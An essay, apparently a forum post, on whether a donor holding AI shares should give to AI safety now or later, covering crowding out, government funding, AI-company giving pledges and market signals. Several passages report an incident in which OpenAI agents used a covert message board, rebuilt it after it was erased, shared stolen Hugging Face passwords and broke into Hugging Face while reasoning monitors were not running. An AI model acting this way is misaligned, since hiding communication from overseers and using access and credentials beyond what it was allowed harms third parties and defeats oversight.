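In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow development only if the rest of the industry did the same. The filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, since any company seeking investors has reason to present itself as an ordinary business.

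Other developers do less on safety to begin with. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies on their safety practices, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades came too early to measure any reaction to the break-in, but they show that companies working on similar technology at the same time can differ greatly in how much care they take.

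### British money after the break-in

On 24 October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the British government announced about £600 million of new AI funding, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026).

 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these items under AI security:

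| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect biological threats with AI | £100 million |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute (additional money) | £120 million |
| National Cyber Shield, to improve cyber defences with AI agents | £60 million |
| A centre that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |

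The institute receives less than a third of this £415 million. Most of the rest pays for defences against biological and digital attacks, which could limit the damage from a dangerous AI system but would do little to make the system itself safer. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, another contribution in kind.

The Treasury did not say how many years the institute's extra £120 million has to cover. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million, a crowding factor of about 1.7. If it spent all the money in one year, the factor for that year would be 3. With logarithmic returns and a crowding factor of 1.7, a donor who funds the same kind of testing should hedge if the need factor is above 1.7. A tenfold increase in the budget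 would raise that threshold to 10.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had put governments under pressure to act. The timing supports this link, since DSIT had planned to freeze the institute's budget only a year earlier. But the government was already due to present its annual budget, and its statement referred to cyber and biological threats in general, so the incidents may explain only part of the increase.

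### Rules that cost the government little

A government can also increase safety work without funding research. If a law requires developers to test their models before release, the developers pay for the tests.

The American response to the break-in has mostly taken this form, and much of it is still only proposed. In June, a month before the break-in, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that President Trump had yet to issue an executive order that could make companies share new models with regulators before release. In September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he announced an AI task force under the national intelligence director, according to the Washington Examiner. But in November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

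By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

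California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, other developers may spend more on safety to avoid similar lawsuits.

Such rules can make a donor's money either less or more useful. If the MONITOR Act passed, companies might have to pay for the pre-release tests that a charity now funds. But a charity that trains inspectors, or checks whether the companies' tests are any good, would have more to do. Strict regulation also doesn't guarantee careful companies. The Future of Life Institute ranks Mistral, a French company, last on safety, although the EU leads in AI safety regulation.

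### The thermostat argument

An argument from September 2026 implies that safety effort rises when AI becomes more dangerous. If something else reduces the danger, that effort falls, and the danger ends up about as high as before.

In this comparison, companies spend on safety until the next dollar would save them less than a dollar in lawsuits, lost customers and delays. Governments and the public tolerate some visible risk and demand action when incidents exceed it. More capable models are harder to control, so the effort needed to prevent incidents keeps rising. By July 2026, OpenAI's effort had fallen behind what was needed. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company then increased its safety effort.

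A charity that pays for ordinary safety work may lead others to do less, in two ways. If it funds a monitoring tool that a company would soon have built, the company saves the money. If the tool then prevents an incident, governments and other companies stay relaxed and do less than they would have done after the incident. This second effect occurs even when no company would ever have built the tool. This is a reason to favour work that hardly changes how often things visibly go wrong, such as policy advocacy or very ambitious research.

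If each donated dollar displaces d dollars of equally useful safety spending by others, it adds only 1 − d dollars. This is called crowding out, and it can happen even without diminishing returns. If others cut a full dollar for every dollar donated, d is 1 and the donation adds nothing, however little money the field has. Crowding out also affects whether to give now or wait, because d is probably higher once companies and governments have started to pay attention. If d rises from 0.2 today to 0.8 after that, a later dollar adds $0.20 instead of $0.80, or 75% less. These numbers are invented, and one incident at one company isn't enough to estimate the real ones.

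The history of the break-in suggests that d is well below 1 for some work, because OpenAI responded to the visible problem rather than the dangerous one. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the warning did not lead to an adequate response. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI responded within a day, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know that agents were communicating in secret. The security team blocked one route of attack and rebuilt the server, which erased the message board as a side effect, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board, and two days later they were sharing Hugging Face passwords on it.

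OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem. The company concluded only later that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company can repair a server fairly quickly, but if it misunderstands what caused the break-in, it will leave the underlying problem for others to work on.

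Companies may also act too late. OpenAI already had monitors that could read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If a donor had paid an outside group in the spring to persuade OpenAI to extend its monitoring, the donation might have prevented the break-in. It would still be worth nothing in a simple count of displaced effort, because OpenAI made that change by August anyway.

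Someone who accepts the thermostat argument could reply that preventing the break-in would have been a mistake, since it did limited damage and alarmed people. That is only true if the alarm leads to lasting change. After ChatGPT, governments turned their attention elsewhere within about two years, and more than four months after the break-in, Congress had still not passed a law in response. A donor who lets a small accident happen in the hope of a strong reaction might not get one.

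Supporters of this argument accept that it applies only while AI systems are too weak to take control from people. A safety failure at that stage can serve as a warning, and others have time to respond. Once systems are strong enough to take control, the first serious failure may be irreversible, and the money that usually follows an incident would come too late.

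## How much charitable money comes from AI companies' rising value?

Safety funding can also grow without winning over anyone new, as Carol N argues, because many donors already own shares in AI companies. The largest example is Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each promised to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued this pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at $79.4 billion, using the latest price paid by private investors. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing in November (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The same pledge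 had roughly tripled in value in eight months.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the older donors whose exposure to AI Chen pointed out. He invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If the nonprofit kept the shares, it now has far more to give.

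Moskovitz and Tuna also provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI later brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI developers is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next round of money for such groups depends on the share prices of the companies they examine. A crash in those prices would therefore shrink the engineer's savings and the field's budget at the same time.

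### Pledges, holdings and grants

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists the charitable commitments that depend on that price, including TechCrunch's estimates of what employees have pledged. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) gives a value for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. As a baseline, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports how much the funder has committed to AI safety each year.

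| Source of money | Amount | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders, 80% of their shares | $112 billion | November 2026, at $83 a share | Pledged, not binding |
| Anthropic employees | about $23 billion | November 2026, at $95 a share | Pledged (estimate) |
| Anthropic's match for employees | about $53 billion | November 2026, at $95 a share | Promised (estimate) |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | about $74 billion | 23 November 2026, at $87.64 a share | Set aside, no timetable for giving |
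| OpenAI Foundation, 26% of OpenAI | about $130 billion | October 2026 | Owned, mostly not yet given |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | 2024 | Committed in grants |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | 2025 | Committed in grants |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | over $1 billion | 2026 | Projected for the full year |

The first five rows show wealth held at a point in time, while the last three show amounts for a single year. Grant commitments can also take several years to be spent. Coefficient's 2026 total includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, and its recent grants to Redwood come to more than $70 million over two years.

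About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees, so the match is worth more than twice as much as the pledges. The founders' promise is less firm. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls it a voluntary and revocable expression of intent, and doesn't specify when the money will be given or who will get it.

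The Public Benefit Fund could grow faster than Anthropic's share price. Canelakes reports that the company's board may give the fund another 2% of Anthropic for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. According to TechCrunch, that baseline is the listing price. If the shares reached $124.50, the fund could go from 5% of a $1.5 trillion company to 7% of a $2.25 trillion one, or from $75 billion to about $158 billion. That would be a gain of about 110% for the fund, compared with 50% for the engineer.

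### The projection of $40 billion a year

In an interview published on 3 September 2026, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) traces the figure to a May essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion a year.

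The listing supports Ransohoff's estimate of assets. At $83 a share, the founders' pledge and Anthropic's other commitments are worth about $248 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion brings the total to about $378 billion, slightly above that estimate.

The listing provides no evidence about the 10%. Berger himself called that rate "not a crazy assumption" in July, in a debate published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, and warned that outcomes could vary far more than a single figure suggests. His opponent, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, said that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of new fortunes. At 1.5%, $378 billion would produce $5.7 billion a year, rising to $19 billion at 5%, the minimum that American private foundations must pay out. These figures cover giving to every charitable cause.

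### From a pledge to a grant

Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs, although they can release a portion earlier. A charity that hopes to hire researchers this winter can't use money from these shares to pay them.

The money may then sit for a while in donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction at once and choose the charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold over $300 billion in the United States and pay out only around a quarter of that each year. If a fund pays out a quarter of its balance every year and its investments don't grow, it still has 56% of the original money after two years and 32% after four. If its investments gain a third in a year, it ends the year as large as it began.

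Berger considers these funds a minor problem because he believes they pay out about 20% a year, several times the minimum for private foundations. Reich replied that, despite this average, some people leave the money untouched for a lifetime. He expects the newly rich at AI companies to be tempted to do the same, since they are young and have little time to plan their giving.

Other people doubt that the donors will give much. One commenter on Jeff Kaufman's post *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* wrote in December 2025 that surprisingly few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall, and expected most of the newly rich to find reasons to keep the money. Another thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares. Anthropic did list them less than a year later, but the listing doesn't show how much the donors will give.

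David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy. He still expects the founders to keep their promises eventually, since there is little else they could do with so much money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have given away everything they meant to. But he thinks a sense of extreme danger could make the AI donors move faster.

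Employees' beliefs about AI could also make them slower to give. Transformer reports that outside buyers had trouble finding Anthropic employees willing to sell, because many thought the company was worth more than its valuation. An employee who expects the shares to rise faces the same choice as the engineer and may delay donating for the same reasons. If many employees do this, they will all have more to give later, at about the same time.

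For now, the matching programme is the best evidence that donors mean to give, because employees who never take part lose a large contribution from the company. The founders' $112 billion, the largest single amount from Anthropic, has no such incentive.

### How much will reach safety work

The donors also support many causes besides AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the founders' pledge in a January essay mainly as a response to inequality, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". According to Bradley Olson, Anthropic says that its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the Public Benefit Fund is meant for other kinds of giving. The fund could, for example, help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

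The first grants point the same way. Anthropic has committed $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar groups. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That counts as safety money here, though it came from the company's own budget, not the fund.

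Reich said in the Asterisk debate that the OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. The foundation lists three priority programmes, including AI resilience, which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 local nonprofits that would share $50 million.

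Even funders who have worried about AI for a decade divide their money among causes. AI safety commitments made up about a third of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Like Coefficient, many of Anthropic's donors are close to effective altruism, a movement whose members also care about global poverty and animal welfare.

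Suppose the founders and employees, including the company's match, give a third of their $178 billion to safety, the same share as Coefficient gave in 2025. Suppose also that the OpenAI Foundation gives a tenth of its $130 billion and the Public Benefit Fund gives nothing. Roughly $72 billion, or 19% of the total, would then eventually go to safety. This estimate depends most on the one-third share, which could be too high if the founders concentrate on inequality, or too low if AI seems more dangerous by the time they give.

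The $72 billion would arrive over many years. A payout of 1.5% a year would add $1.1 billion annually, 5% would add $3.6 billion, and 10% would add $7.2 billion. These sums are large compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, but far smaller than the $100 billion a year in Carol N's reply for Manifund, which is more than double Berger's projection for all causes combined.

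These estimates use November's share prices. If AI shares rise further, the new money grows too, which changes what the engineer can gain by waiting. Suppose that safety funding today is $1 billion a year, that this amount continues, and that the new money comes on top. Suppose also that her chip shares rise at the same rate as the donors' shares. With logarithmic returns and no change in need (η = 1 and u = 1), a dollar that she holds does the following amount of good, compared with one she spends now:

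| Yearly payout by AI donors | AI shares unchanged | AI shares up fourfold | AI shares up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A tenfold gain barely helps her in the lower two rows, because it multiplies most of the other money by ten as well. With a payout of 5%, no share price would lift the figure above 0.28, so she would need a different reason to wait. For example, if a dollar were four times as useful later, then at that same payout, holding would be slightly better than spending once her shares had quadrupled.

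If returns diminish more slowly, with η = 0.5, the same fourfold rise makes holding and spending almost equal, and a tenfold rise makes a held dollar 1.6 times as useful as one spent now. The table also leaves out current safety funders other than Coefficient. Including them would make the proportional increase in safety funding smaller and strengthen the case for holding.

### Giving before the money arrives

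Kaufman, who directs work on detecting biological threats at the nonprofit SecureBio, usually gives away half of his income. In December 2025, he was considering giving some of his savings too because of the expected wave of donations from Anthropic donors (Kaufman 2025, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*).

He imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give all of it now or half in each year. If she gives it all now, the second $100,000 raises this year's budget from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or 9%. If she saves that $100,000 for next year, it raises that year's budget from $10 million to $10.1 million, or 1%.

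With logarithmic returns, the early $100,000 does about nine times as much good. But Kaufman explained in the comments that he was thinking more about how charities grow than about diminishing returns. An organisation that gets more money this year can hire and train people, so it is better prepared to spend the $10 million well. He had learned from running his own project that growth takes time. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Coefficient began to fund it.

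The example leaves out any return on the money that the donor keeps. Under logarithmic returns, a donor with AI shares could do as much good by waiting a year if the shares rose about ninefold. When Kaufman wrote, people were discussing a listing of Anthropic at $300 billion. Within a year it listed at five times that valuation, but its shares rose less than fivefold because the company had issued new ones to raise money. So even an owner of one of the most successful AI investments would have done less good by waiting, if the charity's other income had grown as in the example.

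A commenter replied that large funders can also see the new money coming, so they should shift their spending toward the years when a dollar does more good, until it does equal good in every year. If they had done this, Kaufman would gain nothing by hurrying to give. The commenter thought it would be surprising if Coefficient and GiveWell had misjudged the future so badly that a dollar became much less useful between 2025 and 2026.

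Suppose one foundation controls $6 million of the $10 million due to Kaufman's charity next year. It can bring $4.5 million forward, giving the charity $5.5 million in each year. Another $100,000 would then add 1.8% in either year. If the foundation controls only $2 million, bringing it all forward gives the charity just $3 million this year and $8 million next year. An extra $100,000 would then add 3.3% this year or about 1.3% next year, so giving early is still more than twice as good. The reply therefore depends on how much of the future money belongs to people who can spend it today. If the foundation's investments are growing, it should also keep more for later than this example implies.

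Coefficient has moved in the direction the commenter recommended. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Berger wrote that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was eager to give faster. BusinessDay reported a plan for Coefficient to grow by half in 2026 and by half again the year after. By September it was on track to double its total giving, to $2 billion. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Tuna writes in Stanford PACS (2026) that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", fast enough to use up their fortune.

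This is only partly a response to the expected wave of donations. Coefficient's first stated reason for its growth is that transformative AI may arrive sooner than it had thought, and its second is the new donors. It would probably have sped up somewhat even if Anthropic's employees had planned to donate nothing.

Even so, Kaufman was probably right to give early. Coefficient's AI safety commitments nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so under logarithmic returns a dollar given in 2025 was worth almost three times as much as one given in 2026, unless the opportunities improved. Coefficient says that they did, and that it found many projects worth funding. Better opportunities would make the difference smaller, but it is hard to believe that they improved threefold in one year. The additional money in 2026 came mainly from an existing funder, since most of Anthropic's staff still could not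 sell their shares.

Coefficient does not believe that it has evened out the value of money across the coming years either. It writes that resources received today "are worth more than resources arriving in two years", because organisations need time to hire and plan. A funder that had moved enough of its spending to earlier years would value the two equally. Coefficient says the main obstacle to spending sooner is staff time, so it has shortened its investigations and started giving larger grants. It also cannot speed up the arrival of money from the shares of Anthropic's employees and founders, which makes up most of what it expects to receive.

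This gives smaller donors a chance to make a difference until at least the spring of 2027, but more at some groups than at others. Redwood and Epoch AI already have large grants for the next few years, so another $100,000 would make little difference to either. A new group that Coefficient's staff have not had time to examine may, like Kaufman's charity, have a small budget now and the prospect of a much larger one later.

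## Do AI assets gain value before, during or after public recognition?

If the engineer's shares rise before other funders arrive, she can sell them and give while a dollar given to AI safety still does a lot of good. If premise 1 of the crowding argument is right, and AI-linked assets gain most when the public recognizes AI progress, she doesn't get that chance.

A share price moves when investors change their expectations of future profits, which can be years before the profits arrive or a government acts. In 1954, according to a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of comparable metals stayed flat. Nobody had published anything about lithium's role in the bomb, but the economist Armen Alchian identified it from the share prices.

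Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if AI transforms the economy and $50 if it doesn't. Leaving aside interest and compensation for risk, investors will pay about $98 for it if they put the chance of transformation at 5%, $240 at 20%, and $525 at 50%. The price rises more than fivefold by the time transformation is as likely as not, and less than doubles between then and certainty. So if governments start spending only when transformation looks nearly certain, the engineer can take most of her gain before public money arrives. If the odds fall to zero instead, her share is worth $50, the kind of loss a hedger accepts.

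Investors can also act faster than other groups. An investor who changes her mind about AI can buy shares the same day, while a government usually waits for its next budget and a foundation has to find staff to evaluate grants. The public may notice AI progress before any of these groups, but it has no safety budget.

### Prices and signs of recognition since ChatGPT

The table below tracks the value of Anthropic and of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The first two Anthropic valuations come from *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). The 2026 Nvidia figures come from *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (The Brussels Times, 2026), *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (Bloomberg, 2026) and *英伟达市值两日蒸发超6000亿美元* (Zheng, 2026), a Chinese report on November's fall in share prices.

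| Date | AI-linked assets | Signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Nvidia about $360 billion | OpenAI has just released ChatGPT |
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic $4.1 billion | 58% of American adults have heard of ChatGPT; Britain promises £100 million for a taskforce |
| November 2023 | Nvidia about $1.1 trillion | First international AI safety summit; the US launches its safety institute |
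| February 2025 | Nvidia about $3.3 trillion | Paris summit turns from safety to investment |
| October 2025 | Nvidia about $5 trillion | Coefficient Giving is on its way to doubling its yearly AI safety commitments |
| January 2026 | Anthropic about $350 billion | Anthropic's chief executive warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs |
| Late August 2026 | Nvidia above $5.4 trillion | OpenAI has disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier |
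| 6 October 2026 | Nvidia close to $6 trillion | Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a halt to superintelligence research; President Trump has called fears of extinction a "hoax", then announced an AI task force |
| 5 November 2026 | Nvidia about $4.4 trillion | Midterm voters have backed limits on data centres |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic about $1.5 trillion, at $83 a share | Anthropic's listing documents warn of existential risks from AI |
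| Late November to early December 2026 | Anthropic $87.64 a share (23 November) | Congress has three major AI proposals before it, none yet law |

Anthropic's valuation depends on how many shares one counts. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) is consistent with about 18 billion shares at the listing price. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) is consistent with the same count, since it reports a value of more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. But Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a closing price of $97, which implies only about 13.4 billion shares and a value of $1.1 trillion at the listing price.

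From the end of 2022 to 6 October 2026, Nvidia's value rose about 17-fold. The timing of that gain looks very different depending on which event counts as recognition:

| Sign of recognition | Nvidia's growth from the end of 2022 | Further growth to 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First safety summit, November 2023 | 3 times | 5.5 times |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, July 2026 | 14 times | 1.2 times |

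The last row uses Nvidia's value in late August, just before it reported its results. The jump to $5.4 trillion came from those results, not from alarm about the break-in. Nvidia had more than doubled its revenue and profit, and it forecast 70% growth for its next financial year, while analysts had expected 45%.

Most of Nvidia's gain came after the first wave of government interest in 2023, and nearly all of it came before the alarm of 2026, so the answer depends on which of these counts as public recognition. Nvidia's value also nearly doubled after the Paris summit, even though the American and British governments had by then lost much of their interest in safety.

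For the engineer, the date when other people's money arrived matters more. By October 2025, Nvidia was worth 14 times as much as at the end of 2022. Coefficient Giving doubled its AI safety commitments that year and nearly tripled them the next. Someone who held Nvidia shares over that period, then sold them and donated the proceeds immediately, would have given before much of the new charitable money arrived. If returns to funding are logarithmic and the need stayed the same, waiting would have been a mistake only if safety funding had grown more than 14-fold in under three years.

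This example was chosen with hindsight. Nvidia did far better than most investments, and a donor choosing AI shares in 2022 could easily have picked a worse one. Nvidia's shares had also lost about half their value during 2022, so the starting point makes the later gain look larger.

Anthropic's record is harder to use. Its value grew about 85-fold between spring 2023 and January 2026, then roughly another fourfold by its listing. Existing shares gained less because the company kept issuing new ones. A private company's valuation also changes mostly when it raises money, so it is hard to tell whether investors changed their minds before or after a particular event.

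Most Anthropic employees still can't sell the bulk of their shares, so much of their gain on paper is not yet money they can give. They may have no head start as donors, even if investors recognised the company's value before the public did.

### The argument from interest rates

High AI share prices might suggest that investors already expect AI to transform society. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that investors expected nothing of the kind, and that long-term interest rates were a better guide than shares. They start from a standard equation in economics:

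r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it.

People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save. This leaves less money to lend, so interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, economic growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the post's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31%.

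At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model that allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives and whether it kills everyone. The model gives a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of such AI and 5.9% with a 45% chance of it by 2043, a probability based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model's rates are somewhat too high even without AI, so the difference of about three percentage points is more informative than either rate. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 points.

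Their two possible explanations were that transformative AI was probably decades away, or that investors were badly wrong and someone who saw this could make a great deal of money once other investors caught on. In the second case, the main revaluation would still be in the future, as premise 1 requires.

Share prices are a poor substitute for interest rates in this argument. Shares are worthless to people who are dead, so a high price isn't evidence that investors fear extinction. Even if AI goes well, higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $67 now at a real rate of 2%, but only $31 at 6%. Expected profits would have to more than double to keep the share price the same. The engineer therefore cannot assume her shares will soar when investors accept that AI will transform the economy. They could fall if her company's profits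 don't rise fast enough.

One weakness of the interest rate argument is that an investor who expects transformative AI has little reason to bet on it. If the winnings arrive shortly before extinction, or just as everyone becomes rich, they are of little use to her. She might prefer to spend more now, but a few people spending more will hardly move interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that an AI system might take over too quickly for prices to correct.

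They suggest that donors who think rates are too low could instead borrow now and fund work such as AI safety immediately. This does not require the market ever to correct. A donor who borrows also gives before the newcomers do, an advantage the engineer loses by holding her shares.

### What later tests found

Real interest rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By August it was around 3%, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026).

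That is 1.4 percentage points above the rate at the end of 2022. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add 1.1 points, so the rise could reflect a modest expectation of such AI, but it could also have other causes. Halperin attributed most of it to central banks' fight against inflation and still saw no sign that investors expected transformation within five or ten years. Investors who spoke to Robertson blamed heavy borrowing by technology companies and governments. Companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. A company may borrow to build data centres because it expects good profits, even if nobody expects the economy to grow by 30% a year.

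In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect on interest rates. They compared yields on US government bonds (the annual return that buyers receive) before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

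Andrews and Farboodi separated good news about AI progress from bad using Metaculus, a forecasting website. They checked whether each release moved the forecast arrival date of general AI earlier or later. The fall in yields was statistically significant only around releases that moved the date earlier. This suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI progress, but under the simple theory, faster growth should push yields up.

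The releases may have made investors expect slightly lower growth in spending, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. But yields could also have fallen if investors became more optimistic about AI. If most of the gains go to wealthy shareholders who save much of their income, more money will flow into safe bonds, which lowers yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

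*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, which has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI news, the changes in its four estimates add up to declines of 0.23 to 0.35 points. If AI news were behind the overall rise, the estimates should have gone up in those periods.

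When AI shares dropped in November 2026, two-year and ten-year government yields fell too, but the yield that investors expected on ten-year bonds a decade later did not. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as a sign that government deficits are keeping long-term rates high. A few days of trading aren't conclusive, but together with the event studies they make it hard to attribute today's 3% rate to investors finally accepting that transformative AI is coming.

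### Whether a larger rise lies ahead

Nvidia's share price also suggests that investors are not yet paying for a transformed economy. When the company's market value approached $6 trillion in October, Bloomberg reported that its valuation was near a multi-year low relative to its profits, which had grown quickly. Investors may have doubted that the profits would last. If they came to expect decades of rapid growth, they might pay far more for the shares.

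But another tenfold rise would take Nvidia from $6 trillion to $60 trillion, nearly twice the yearly output of the US economy. A company could be worth that much if AI made the whole economy several times larger, and investors would probably have to expect growth like that first. Governments and large donors would very likely have noticed by then. So premise 1 fits the past few years badly, but it is more plausible for the very large gains that a donor might still hope for. A smaller gain, such as a doubling, could still come from ordinary profits while governments pay little attention.

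### Gradual, sudden and reversed recognition

The engineer's head start depends on how recognition happens. If it is gradual, investors raise their estimates over several years and funders follow. She can sell in stages as her shares rise, without guessing the best moment. If returns to safety funding are logarithmic and the need for it stays the same, waiting does more good when her shares have grown by a larger percentage than safety funding by the time she sells. Nvidia's record between 2022 and 2025 looks most like this gradual case, although a donor could not have known in advance how long funding would lag behind the shares.

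Recognition could instead come suddenly, shortly before transformative AI arrives. If her shares rose tenfold in a month, other funders would have little time to respond. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, the British government took three months to announce new money, and announcing it is quicker than spending it. If she sold and gave immediately, total safety funding might hardly have changed, and holding would have been better than giving now as long as a dollar still did more than a tenth as much good as it does today. If there is a one in three chance that events move too fast for her to sell at all, a dollar would have to do more than about 15% as much good. The crowding objection mostly doesn't apply in this case, but she has to worry about whether anyone can still use the money in time.

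Recognition might also push AI shares down. In February 2026, a widely read essay described a scenario in which AI replaces office workers and destroys consumer demand, and the stock market fell soon afterwards. It is uncertain whether the essay contributed to the fall, but the Mercatus Center interview treats the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look.

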